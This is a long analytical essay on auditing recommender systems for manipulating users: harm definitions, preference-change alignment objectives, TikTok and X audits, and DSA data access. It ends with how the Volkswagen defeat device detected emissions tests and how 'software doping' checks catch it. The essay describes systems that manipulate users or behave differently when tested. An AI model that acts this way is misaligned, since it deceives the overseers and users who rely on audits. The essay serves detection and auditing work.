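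The method scores each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under some default action. In the two-session example, suppose the viewer's mood is the delicate state and the calm clip is the default. The outrage clip then scores 9 minutes, as calculated earlier, and the calm clip scores 10, so the controller picks calm. If outrage were the default, both clips would be credited with the 9 minutes an angry viewer watches tomorrow, and calm would still win, 14 to 13. Under either default, the controller gets no credit for making the viewer angry.

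The controller can still respond to changes it didn't set out to cause. In one test, an agent earns more if it reaches an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent trained with a path-specific objective takes the long way round, but it uses the short path if the person has ended up in the river by accident.

A system with no incentive to change its users can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues also tried their method in the toy news feed that Krueger and colleagues had built. It slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed them. The method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do damage. Farquhar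 and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people encounter influences from many directions, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. An auditor would therefore still need to measure the shift, even if the developer could show that the feed had no incentive to cause one.

### When is a shift a harm?

The size of an induced shift doesn't tell us whether it was bad for the person. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a formula that compares how well off the person is with how they would have been under a default action:

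h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action taken, ā the default action, x the circumstances and y the actual outcome. The sum runs over every outcome y* that might have followed the default action, and U measures how good each outcome is for the person. The formula adds up how much better off the person would have been under each y*, weighted by its probability. Outcomes worse than the actual one count as zero, so they can't cancel out the harm.

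Suppose half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. A trial would find the same survival rate for both, but treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the people treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. Similarly, two feeds could have the same average effect on mood even if only one of them made anyone worse off.

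The figure of 0.1 assumes that the patients killed by treatment 2 were as likely as anyone else to recover untreated. If they would all have died anyway, the harm would be 0, and if they would all have recovered, it would be 0.2. The trial results would be the same in all three cases. Similarly, a randomised experiment on a feed can measure the average effect well and still leave a wide range of possible values for the harm, unless researchers also know a lot about how different users respond.

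*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) offers a rival definition of harm with two main conditions. The person's outcome must be worse than some default level of wellbeing, and taking the action instead of some alternative must have caused this outcome instead of a better one. To test for causation, an analyst can change the action while holding some other facts as they actually were.

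This helps when something else would have caused the same harm. Suppose an app gets a teenager hooked on outrage, and a rival app would otherwise have done so a week later. He would have been no better off without the first app, so the basic formula gives a harm of zero. Beckers and colleagues can hold fixed the fact that the rival app didn't hook him. He would then have been fine without the first app, so it harmed him. Richens and colleagues can reach the same answer with an extended version of their formula, which ignores the first app's effect on what the rival does.

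The two accounts still disagree about a case that Richens and his co-authors devised as an objection to the rival definition. A soldier is drowning, and an officer on the riverbank has a duty to help if he can. Two enemy snipers are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays where he is, and the second sniper kills the soldier.

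Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, with a rescue attempt as the default action. If the officer had attempted a rescue, the first sniper would have killed the soldier, so the formula gives max{0, 0 − 0} = 0, and the officer did no harm. The rival definition needs a default level of wellbeing above 0, because otherwise even the fatal shot would count as harmless. It also lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't fire. If the officer had attempted a rescue under that condition, the second sniper wouldn't have fired either and the soldier would have lived, so by this test the officer harmed him.

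The first verdict seems more sensible, since the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But Beckers and his co-authors have a counterexample of their own, in which a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the guideline treatment is the default action, the formula compares the treatment with itself and gives a harm of zero. Richens and his co-authors answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that "no treatment" is the obvious one here. That is reasonable, but users of the formula must choose the default themselves. If an auditor chose the industry's usual engagement-ranked feed, that feed could never count as harmful.

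### Every baseline needs a defence

Using a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action doesn't avoid the problem. Beckers and his co-authors give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. This harms a waiter in the US, where he can expect one, but not in European countries where tips aren't customary. The two cases are otherwise the same, so the verdict depends entirely on what people think the waiter is due. Beckers and his co-authors consider this flexibility an advantage because it shows what people are really disagreeing about.

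A claim that a system induced a shift from a stated baseline is factual, but treating that baseline as how things ought to be is a value judgement. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and hardly anyone would choose a random feed. Having no system isn't necessarily better either. A lonely person might become more depressed if left alone, and penalising a chatbot for changing that outcome would discourage it from helping.

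*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change, including satisfying people's initial preferences, their final ones and the ones they would have developed naturally. Every objective either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that the system could often do nothing useful.

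One of their examples is a user who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that maximises the total of the ratings he gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is greater than zero. He would have been appalled by the change beforehand but is satisfied after it. The researchers point out that a different story with the same numbers could make the influence seem desirable, so the mathematics can't settle whether to trust his earlier or later judgment.

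They also propose a rule that avoids choosing between them: the system may influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. In the conspiracy example, this means never showing him the theories. The rule protects people well, but it would also prevent a lot of useful influence, because one version's objection is enough to rule it out. It also needs a definition of "doing nothing", which for a feed again means choosing between a chronological feed, a random feed and no app.

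### Asking people how they want to change

Perhaps users should judge whether a change is welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, criticise both the natural-shift penalty and path-specific objectives for ignoring whether users welcome a change. They argue that this depends on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. If a feed of recipes changed his mind, the induced shift would be large, but he would be pleased. Someone with a guilty pleasure, by contrast, enjoys something but wishes they didn't.

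Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that people care about how their preferences change. The user whose interest in outrage rose to 0.50 might be glad to have become more political but object that an app did this by making her angry. An auditor would need to ask her about both the result and the method.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a feed could warn users how a recommendation might change them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. A user who had watched several 1970s musicals could then say whether those choices reflected a real interest, and the feed could ignore them if they didn't.

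This kind of consent requires the feed to predict its own effects, so it relies on the same sort of user model as the penalty. If the model underestimates the shift, as it did in the simulation, users will agree to a smaller change than the one they undergo. Franklin and colleagues also note that people may not report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can affect their answers.

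A more serious problem is that a system might change the meta-preferences too. A conspiracy theorist, for example, may sincerely say he is glad that someone changed his mind. Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but they concede that a feed could first change what users want to want and then give it to them with their full consent. They leave open how easy this would be.

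*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes testing for "reflective endorsement", meaning that people still support what happened when they judge it by the preferences they have at the end. The test makes sense for changes that are unpleasant at first, such as taking up exercise, but the conspiracy theorist would pass it too. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the result depends on when someone asks and that the details of the test involve value judgements.

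Asking people beforehand isn't fully reliable either. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) found that people who could set the difficulty of their own behaviour-change programme made it easier over time, but expected to make it harder again soon. It isn't obvious whether a system should follow their original plan, the easier settings they now choose, or the stricter ones they keep expecting to return to.

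An auditor could ask people before and after they use a system whether they want a given change, and count the change as welcome only if they say yes both times. This test would approve the recipe feed and flag the conspiracy theories. But it would also flag changes that people couldn't have asked for in advance, such as coming to love a kind of music they had never heard.

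## How do outside auditors test a system they cannot open?

Outside auditors usually cannot run an A/B test on a company's feed, or retrain its model and compare the results, as the company can. They instead run black-box audits, which rely only on what goes into the system and what comes out. For a video feed, the inputs include searches, likes and watch time, and the outputs are the videos that appear.

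Auditors mainly get evidence in four ways: they collect posts in bulk, ask users for their records, run automated accounts, or reorder what real users see. Bulk posts show what is on a platform and users' records show what people watched, but neither shows much about what the feed caused. Automated accounts and reordered feeds are closer to experiments.

### Posts in bulk and donated records

Researchers can collect posts by scraping (copying pages automatically) or through an official interface (an API) that lets outside software request data. Both methods are fairly cheap and cover a lot of material. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes a survey in which professional fact-checkers labelled random samples of posts, weighted by how many people had seen them. They found false or misleading information in 25% of the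 TikTok sample (up from about 20% in the first round), 15% of the Facebook sample and 12% of the YouTube sample.

These figures measure how common misleading posts are on the sampled topics, but not whether a feed steers anyone towards them. The 25% could come from a feed that treats everybody alike or from one that shows a minority far more of these posts than it shows others. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, similarly consider official APIs useful for studying content but not the algorithm behind it. YouTube's API did once let researchers trace recommendations, and many audits relied on this, but *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that it no longer does.

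Under EU privacy law, real users can ask a company for the data it holds on them and donate it to researchers. Vombatkere and colleagues combined such records with automated accounts and found that TikTok based only about 30–50% of its videos on the user's interests. Researchers have to recruit donors and protect some very private records, and people who volunteer may not be typical. Researchers also have no baseline, so if a donor's viewing history gets gloomier over the winter, they can't tell from the record what a different feed would have offered.

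### Accounts that imitate users

In a sock-puppet audit, automated accounts imitate users and record what they are shown. The *Wall Street Journal* made the method famous in 2021, when it ran more than 100 such accounts on TikTok. The accounts revealed their assigned interests only by lingering on certain videos. One lingered on sad videos, and after about 36 minutes, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than bots.

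That objection is reasonable, and it applies to most sock-puppet audits. The method gives researchers a lot of control, but the accounts' behaviour is artificial, and the platform may recognise them and treat them differently. These audits also take more work than they appear to. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating earlier audits of TikTok, partly because the site had changed and the old code no longer worked.

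Mosnar and colleagues also got different results from the original audits. An earlier audit had found that following an account influenced the feed most, but in their version, run more than three and a half years later, watch time mattered most. They then requested their own bots' data from TikTok, which suggested that some of the bots' likes and follows had not affected the feed. The follow button on the website didn't seem to work even for ordinary accounts. Choosing a different metric could also reverse a finding. Results from this kind of audit are therefore somewhat fragile and may not hold at a later date.

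### One audit, from hypothesis to verdict

AI-Auditology, a project at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava, built tools for auditing TikTok and YouTube Shorts. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), one of the project's TikTok audits, examined whether the feed amplifies an interest once a user shows it, and whether it pushes the user towards one side of an argument. A feed could do the first without the second, for instance by showing someone far more politics while favouring neither left nor right.

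The researchers created 68 accounts with American locations and ages of 18–24, half male and half female. Each account had one polarising topic: flat earth, vaccines, climate change or US politics. Accounts with the same topic were split by the stance they liked, so one group liked videos supporting vaccination and another liked videos opposing it. Eight accounts shared each combination of topic and stance, which made it less likely that one odd account would skew the results.

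Each account began by searching for its topic, then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 matching videos. Half of the 64 single-stance accounts, four from each combination, also did this for cooking, a neutral topic. After waiting a day, all 64 browsed TikTok's "For You" feed for up to an hour a day for 15 days in September 2025. The other four accounts rewarded both sides of US politics equally and browsed for nine days in January 2026.

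GPT-4.1, a language model, judged each video from its description and a transcript. If the video matched the account's topic and stance, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it. The single-stance accounts did the same with any cooking video they were shown. They skipped everything else after a second or two. In a test on 350 videos, the model identified the topic correctly 95–98% of the time and the stance 90–100% of the time, though the stance figures come from only 50 videos per topic.

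The researchers measured amplification by tracking the share of videos that matched an account's interests. They scored stance from +1, if every video on the topic was supportive, to −1, if every one was opposed. For US politics, "support" meant right-leaning and "oppose" meant left-leaning. Drift is a change in the stance score over time, so a feed that stayed at −0.7 throughout would have a strong slant but no drift.

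They compared the groups with a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the observations from two groups together and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not truly differ.

In the accounts that started with both cooking and a polarising topic, the share of matching videos quickly rose to about 70%, but these were nearly all cooking videos. The accounts that started with only a polarising topic gave a more varied picture. There were eight of them per topic, and over the 15 days they encountered these numbers of videos on their topic:

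| Topic | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

TikTok amplified an interest in politics, but let an interest in vaccines or climate change fade and showed cooking videos instead. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity fully explains the difference, because vaccine and politics hashtags are similarly popular. But the test accounts liked every cooking video they saw, which gave TikTok an easy alternative to recommend.

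Politics accounts that rewarded one stance mostly received that stance, with no drift. The four accounts that rewarded both sides got a feed that leaned left from the start (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻²²). The left-leaning share of their political videos rose from roughly 85% to roughly 90%, which moved their score from about −0.7 to about −0.8.

That number looks overwhelming, but it concerns the lean and not the small drift, and there were only four accounts. Videos within an account aren't independent, because each one depends partly on what the account liked before. Suppose we count each account once, and assume that an account is equally likely to lean either way. All four would then lean the same way by chance one time in eight. I would treat the stance drift as a lead worth following up, and the amplification of politics as much better supported. -- 

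### What a control group adds

Pecher and colleagues used cooking as their point of comparison and had no accounts that skipped everything. They acknowledge that events in the US might explain the leftward lean. Running such accounts at the same time would have helped to separate TikTok's response from a change in what people were posting, because both groups would have been exposed to the same news.

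Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a stricter design in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They worked out how to replay the network traffic that TikTok's app sends, which let them copy one account's viewing history into several new accounts. One copy then skipped videos on a topic, another marked them "Not Interested", and baseline accounts skipped every video. They ran this test five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, with 200 videos in each phase.

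Both signals reduced the unwanted videos, and "Not Interested" usually worked better, although TikTok hides it in a menu. In the last phase, some clones started watching the topic again while others kept rejecting it. Many of the feeds in the first group filled up with the topic again, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. Because the clones shared a history and ran simultaneously, a passing trend can't easily explain the difference between the two groups. For someone trying to give up a habit, a brief lapse may bring the old feed back.

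### Two inputs that should be treated alike

Some rules for feeds require that two kinds of user see similar things. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) proposes a general test for such rules. The regulator lists pairs of inputs that the algorithm should treat alike. For example, a rule might require that two users who differ only in whether they lean left or right get similar medical advice about COVID-19. The auditor runs the algorithm on both inputs and checks whether the resulting feeds are distinguishable.

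Suppose each feed contains m posts, drawn from a distribution with r unknown parameters. The auditor estimates the parameters from each feed, calls the estimates θ and θ′, and reports a violation if

(θ − θ′)ᵀ I(θ) (θ − θ′) ≥ (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

The left side is the gap between the two feeds, weighted by the Fisher information I, which measures how precisely the auditor can estimate the parameters from the posts. The right side is a threshold from the chi-squared distribution, a standard way to judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. The auditor chooses ε, the false alarm rate they will accept.

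The simplest case has one parameter, such as the share of medical posts that come from health authorities. With m = 100 posts and ε = 5%, the threshold is 0.02 × 3.84 = 0.077. If the left-leaning user's share is 50% and the right-leaning user's is 35%, the left side of the inequality is 0.15² ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.09, which is a violation. If the second share is 40%, the left side is 0.04 and the feed passes. With 1,000 posts, the threshold drops to 0.0077 and the same ten-point gap is a violation.

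Cen and Shah prove that, as the number of posts grows, the probability of flagging a feed that treats both inputs alike is at most ε. With a single parameter, the test also becomes as good at catching violations as any test that is more likely to flag a feed that violates the requirement than one that complies. The estimator acts like the most gullible possible user, who believes whatever the feed implies. Cen and Shah interpret a pass to mean that even this user would form nearly the same beliefs from either feed, so nobody's decisions should reveal which one they saw. The auditor needs no personal data to establish this.

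The proof assumes that posts are independent draws from a mathematically well-behaved family of distributions, and that the auditor has chosen a suitable family. Posts in real feeds are unlikely to be fully independent, because what a platform shows next often depends on what it has just shown. The ε guarantee also applies to each pair separately, so an auditor who tests 100 pairs at 5% should expect up to about five false alarms.

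A more varied feed passes the test more easily. In the example, a gap between 50% and 40% passes with 100 posts, but a gap between 90% and 80% gives 0.01 ÷ 0.09 = 0.11 and fails. Cen and Shah welcome this because it encourages platforms to show a mix of views, but it also gives a platform with a mixed feed more room to treat people differently. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) extends the approach to feeds that an auditor monitors over time.

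A feed that manipulates everyone in the same way would pass this test. The test is better suited to catching a system that singles people out, like the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations that encouraged harmful behaviour mainly in gullible users. An auditor could give such a chatbot two conversations that differ only in how gullible the user seems.

Outsiders can't simply change an input to a live feed and run the algorithm again. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, approximated this with 1,120 automated accounts on X, over 24 days around and after the 2024 US election. They wrote 14 personas and gave each 80 accounts, all run by GPT-4o with the same instructions. For each persona, 20 accounts served as a baseline, and three other groups of 20 differed from it in the age, gender or location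 that X could see or infer.

Averaged over all personas, these changes made little difference. Within individual personas, the researchers found about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, so perhaps half of them are flukes. The results were clearer when they compared each account's algorithmic feed with its chronological one. X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts. It also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so this difference is the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone.

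### Reordering real people's feeds

Automated accounts can reveal what a feed shows, but they have no moods or opinions, so measuring how the feed changes these requires people. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that measured such changes without X's cooperation. *Science* published a version of the study in 2025.

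Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. The server then returned the feed in a new order, which added about three seconds to the first load.

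The study took place in the summer of 2024 and had 1,256 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans. Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, one experiment moved flagged posts far down people's feeds, and the other inserted extra flagged posts. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

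| | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth while using the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

All figures are differences from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-point changes in warmth to about three years of change in American polarisation. The intervals for the final survey only just exclude zero, but the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicted, so the results are less likely to be due to chance. The changes in anger and sadness didn't show up in the final survey. Most participants noticed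 no effect on their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This is strong evidence that the order of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show that X's algorithm makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would, because the baseline was X's normal feed. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram tested a chronological feed during the 2020 election and found no effect on polarisation.

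The method is also demanding. Over 5,600 people began the screening, but fewer than a quarter of that number finished the study, at a cost of $20 each. The method worked only in desktop browsers, though many people use phones, and the study included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. The researchers couldn't draw on all of X's posts, so they took the extra flagged posts from other participants' feeds.

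### Who gets access to the data?

Many audits depend on access that a company grants voluntarily and can withdraw. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X withdrew its free API for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, the following year. The company can also decide which data to share and which questions researchers may ask.

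Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide some of this access. Researchers who want non-public data apply to a national regulator, which vets them and their project and can then require the platform to provide the data. The research must concern systemic risks, such as risks to children or elections. The platform can ask for changes if the request threatens its security or trade secrets. Researchers who meet certain conditions can request public data directly from the platform.

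Researchers have been able to request non-public data since October 2025. The detailed rules let them ask for things like the results of a company's A/B tests, which would give them the baseline that donated records lack. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the EU added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large services in August 2026. Companion apps with fewer users are still not on the list.

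Researchers' experience so far has been mixed. In October 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome to request public data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit the law's lack of a definition of "data" by offering only aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. TikTok provides a cloud platform where approved researchers can analyse public data, but KInIT published a review of its flaws in March 2026. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk in which researcher Katrin Weller presented Article 40 as helpful but imperfect. There is still little public evidence on how often applications for non-public data succeed.

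Article 40 may also protect researchers who don't ask the platform for anything. Automated accounts break TikTok's terms of service, but Pecher and colleagues argue that Article 40 permits them for research on systemic risks. Morosini and colleagues, working in the US, relied on a 2018 court decision and advice from a law clinic.

### Audit-washing

An audit can also make a harmful system look safe. In a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu use the term "audit-washing" for audits that give false assurance because they are inadequate or lack clear standards. This can happen without anyone lying, for example when a company commissions a test too narrow to find the problem.

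AI-Auditology's second TikTok audit shows how much the scope matters. The Digital Services Act bans advertising to minors based on profiling. Solarova, Mosnar and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested this with pairs of accounts, one posing as a minor and one as an adult, that had the same interests. KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) gives the measure they used:

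profiling effect = share of ads matching the account's interest − share of ads on that topic shown to same-age accounts with other interests

For example, if 60% of the ads shown to a fitness account were about fitness, compared with 20% of those shown to other accounts of the same age, the profiling effect would be 40 percentage points. Subtracting the 20% keeps auditors from mistaking ads that are common in everyone's TikTok feed for profiling.

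The audit found that TikTok appeared to follow the rule for formal ads, which companies buy through TikTok's own system. But minors also saw influencers' promotions, many without a proper label, and these closely matched their interests. The profiling was five to eight times as strong as in the formal ads shown to adults. An audit of formal ads alone would have missed this. The audit used only eight accounts, and the researchers dropped politics because their model labelled those videos poorly. On the remaining topics, the model identified the type of ad correctly about 90% of the time.

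Goodman and Trehu's main remedy is to specify who carries out an audit, what it covers, when it takes place and which standards it applies. That would help with the audits that large platforms must commission by law. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the reports from these audits as long, legalistic and hard to understand. *The DSA's Blind Spot* suggests using independent algorithmic audits to check such reports.

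Mosnar and colleagues call for audits that other researchers can reproduce, that cover several platforms and that continue over time. Publishing the code and data helps with this, and AI-Auditology releases its code openly and its data to researchers on request. But if auditors publish the exact searches and accounts before a test, the company can prepare for them, so some details may have to stay secret until the audit is over.

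## How can a system that behaves differently under test be caught?

Official emissions tests for cars followed a published schedule that set the car's speed for every second of the drive, so that any independent laboratory could run the same test. Manufacturers therefore knew exactly what an inspector would do, and some sold diesel cars whose software recognised the test and reduced emissions until it was over. An ordinary black-box audit of a system like this is misleading, because the system behaves best while it is being audited.

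### What the diesel scandal exposed

The engine computer in a diesel car is a controller much like the one in the delivery van, and cleaner exhaust has drawbacks besides higher fuel use. Recirculating exhaust gas through the engine cuts nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which a filter has to trap. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues) cites a legal complaint by New York's attorney general alleging that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the standard was 120,000. Volkswagen therefore had a reason to make less soot and accept more nitrogen oxides, as long as no inspector measured them.

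Volkswagen's defeat device compared the car's behaviour with the pattern of an official test. It kept the emission controls fully on if the two matched and otherwise turned some of them down. Some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen of cheating on 18 September 2015. The company admitted installing the software in 11 million vehicles and has since paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to a Norwegian news report, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

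The EPA's definition of a defeat device covers anything that makes emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. It makes exceptions for starting the engine, emergency vehicles and preventing accidents, and for conditions that the official test already substantially includes. The definition doesn't require the device to recognise a test, so a regulator can object without proving that it does.

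Measuring exhaust on the road can reveal emissions that a laboratory test misses, because ordinary driving rarely resembles the official test. After the scandal broke, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real-world conditions. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan. Road data also prompted a European investigation of Fiat Chrysler.

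A gap between laboratory and road emissions doesn't prove that a car has an illegal device. The engine may have been working harder on a steep climb, for example, and many of the manufacturers in the European tests openly claimed an exemption. A briefing by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that the US and the EU allowed almost identical exemptions but differed in how manufacturers obtained them (ICCT, 2016). In the US, manufacturers had to list every device that alters the emission controls, justify each one and state what it senses. This list helps inspectors because any device missing from it is suspicious.

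### Reading the engine's software

In 2017, Contag and colleagues published an analysis of the software. They worked from copies of the firmware (the program stored in the engine computer) and technical documents that car enthusiasts trade to improve their cars' performance. Bosch made the computer and wrote its code, which carmakers adjusted for each model. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch had created defeat devices that Volkswagen and Fiat then enabled.

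They also wrote a program to search for the Volkswagen device automatically. It successfully analysed 924 copies of firmware, covering eight years and more than a dozen models, and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, or 44%. In 333 of these, the device was set to recognise at least one test pattern. In 247 copies, the program also confirmed that recognising a test changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas. A refined version of the device appeared in December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen.

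The copies came from a collection made by car tuners and from an official portal for repair shops, so the 44% isn't an estimate for cars on the road. The program also recognises only one design, and it couldn't yet detect a separate device that Contag and colleagues found by hand in the Fiat 500X. Still, it took under two minutes per copy on average, at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that holds the car in place while its wheels turn. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in a UC San Diego news release that dynamometer testing was no longer enough.

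Manufacturers protect their products' code as intellectual property, so most outsiders can't study it and need a definition of cheating that they can check from a product's behaviour alone.

### A definition of doped software

*Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) calls software "doped" if its manufacturer has hidden a function in it that deliberately favours someone against the interests of the user or society. One example is a printer that rejects a compatible cartridge because another company made it. But intentions are hard to establish. For example, some iPhones that had been repaired by unauthorised shops stopped working after an update. The cause was a fault in the update, although it looked deliberate. The paper therefore bases its formal definitions on what the software does.

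Their first definition requires, for example, that a printer produce the same output with any compatible cartridge, as long as the document is of a standard type. This catches the doped printer but misses the doped car, because the car behaves correctly on every standard input. A useful definition must also cover inputs outside the official test, but it shouldn't require a car towing a caravan up a mountain to match its laboratory emissions.

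Their solution is to call software "robustly clean" if inputs close to the standard test produce outputs close to the standard result. For software that always responds to the same input in the same way, this means that for every standard input i and every input i′:

if d_in(i, i′) ≤ κ_in, then d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ κ_out

For a car, i is the official test drive, i′ is another drive, and P(i) and P(i′) are the emissions they produce. The function d_in measures the difference between the two drives, and d_out measures the difference between their emissions. The threshold κ_in is the largest difference between drives that the definition covers, and κ_out is the largest difference in emissions that it allows.

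Suppose κ_in is 15 km/h and κ_out is 100 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The standard drive emits 80 mg/km. A second drive stays within 15 km/h of the official speed throughout and emits 300 mg/km. The difference of 220 mg/km exceeds κ_out, so the software fails. It would have passed if the second drive had emitted 180 mg/km or less. If the second drive had strayed 40 km/h from the official speed before the measurement, the definition would not have limited its emissions.

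A car that emitted 300 mg/km on the standard drive and 310 on the other would pass a comparison of the two. Its emissions would be high, but they would be about as high during an inspection, so the ordinary emissions limit should catch it.

D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a toy engine. Its throttle setting, x, goes up to 2, but the laboratory tests only settings up to 1. A clean program emits x/2 units at every setting. A doped program does the same up to 1, but above that it injects too little cleaning fluid and emits x²/2. Between settings 1 and 2, the clean program's emissions rise from 0.5 units to 1, while the doped program's rise from 0.5 to 2. If the allowed difference is 1 unit, the clean program passes and the doped one fails.

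### Doping tests on real cars

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a dynamometer to test a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a Renault diesel engine. A driver followed the official European test of the time, which lasts about 20 minutes. The driver then repeated it with sharper acceleration in four places, and again with the speed varying by up to 5 km/h from the official profile. The researchers allowed a difference of 15 km/h between drives and 180 mg/km between results.

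The car passed the test with sharper acceleration, but the wavering drive produced more than three times the nitrogen oxides of the standard drive. Carbon dioxide emissions were slightly lower than on the standard drive, so burning more fuel doesn't explain the increase. One reason for caution is that the standard drive didn't match the car's data sheet, a mismatch the researchers attributed mainly to a lack of calibration.

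Tests like this are slow and expensive, and rental companies usually forbid them. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), Biewer, Baum and colleagues tried to find suspicious drives before putting a car on a dynamometer. They drove two Audi A6 diesels on public roads and recorded speed, acceleration and emissions through the cars' diagnostic ports. They then predicted the emissions of any other drive by averaging what the car had emitted at similar speeds and accelerations.

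A search program then looked for a drive close to the official test that would leave the smallest margin:

margin = κ_out − |standard emissions − other emissions|

A drive fails if its margin is negative. The program repeatedly makes random changes to a drive and keeps those that shrink the margin. It also keeps some that widen it, so that it doesn't get stuck on a drive that is worse than similar ones but not the worst overall. It stops when it finds a drive that fails or after 3,000 attempts.

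The researchers based the allowed differences on EU rules, which now require road tests as well as laboratory tests. The laboratory limit is 80 mg/km, and the road limit is 168 mg/km for the older Audi and 120 mg/km for the newer one, so the allowed differences are 88 mg/km and 40 mg/km.

| Car and drive | Standard drive (mg/km) | Other drive (mg/km) | Difference | Allowed difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
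| Nissan, sharper acceleration | 180 | 204 | 24 | 180 | Pass |
| Nissan, wavering speed | 180 | 584 | 404 | 180 | Fail |
| Older Audi, predicted | 86 | 182 | 96 | 88 | Fail |
| Newer Audi, predicted | 9 | 11 | 2 | 40 | No violation found |

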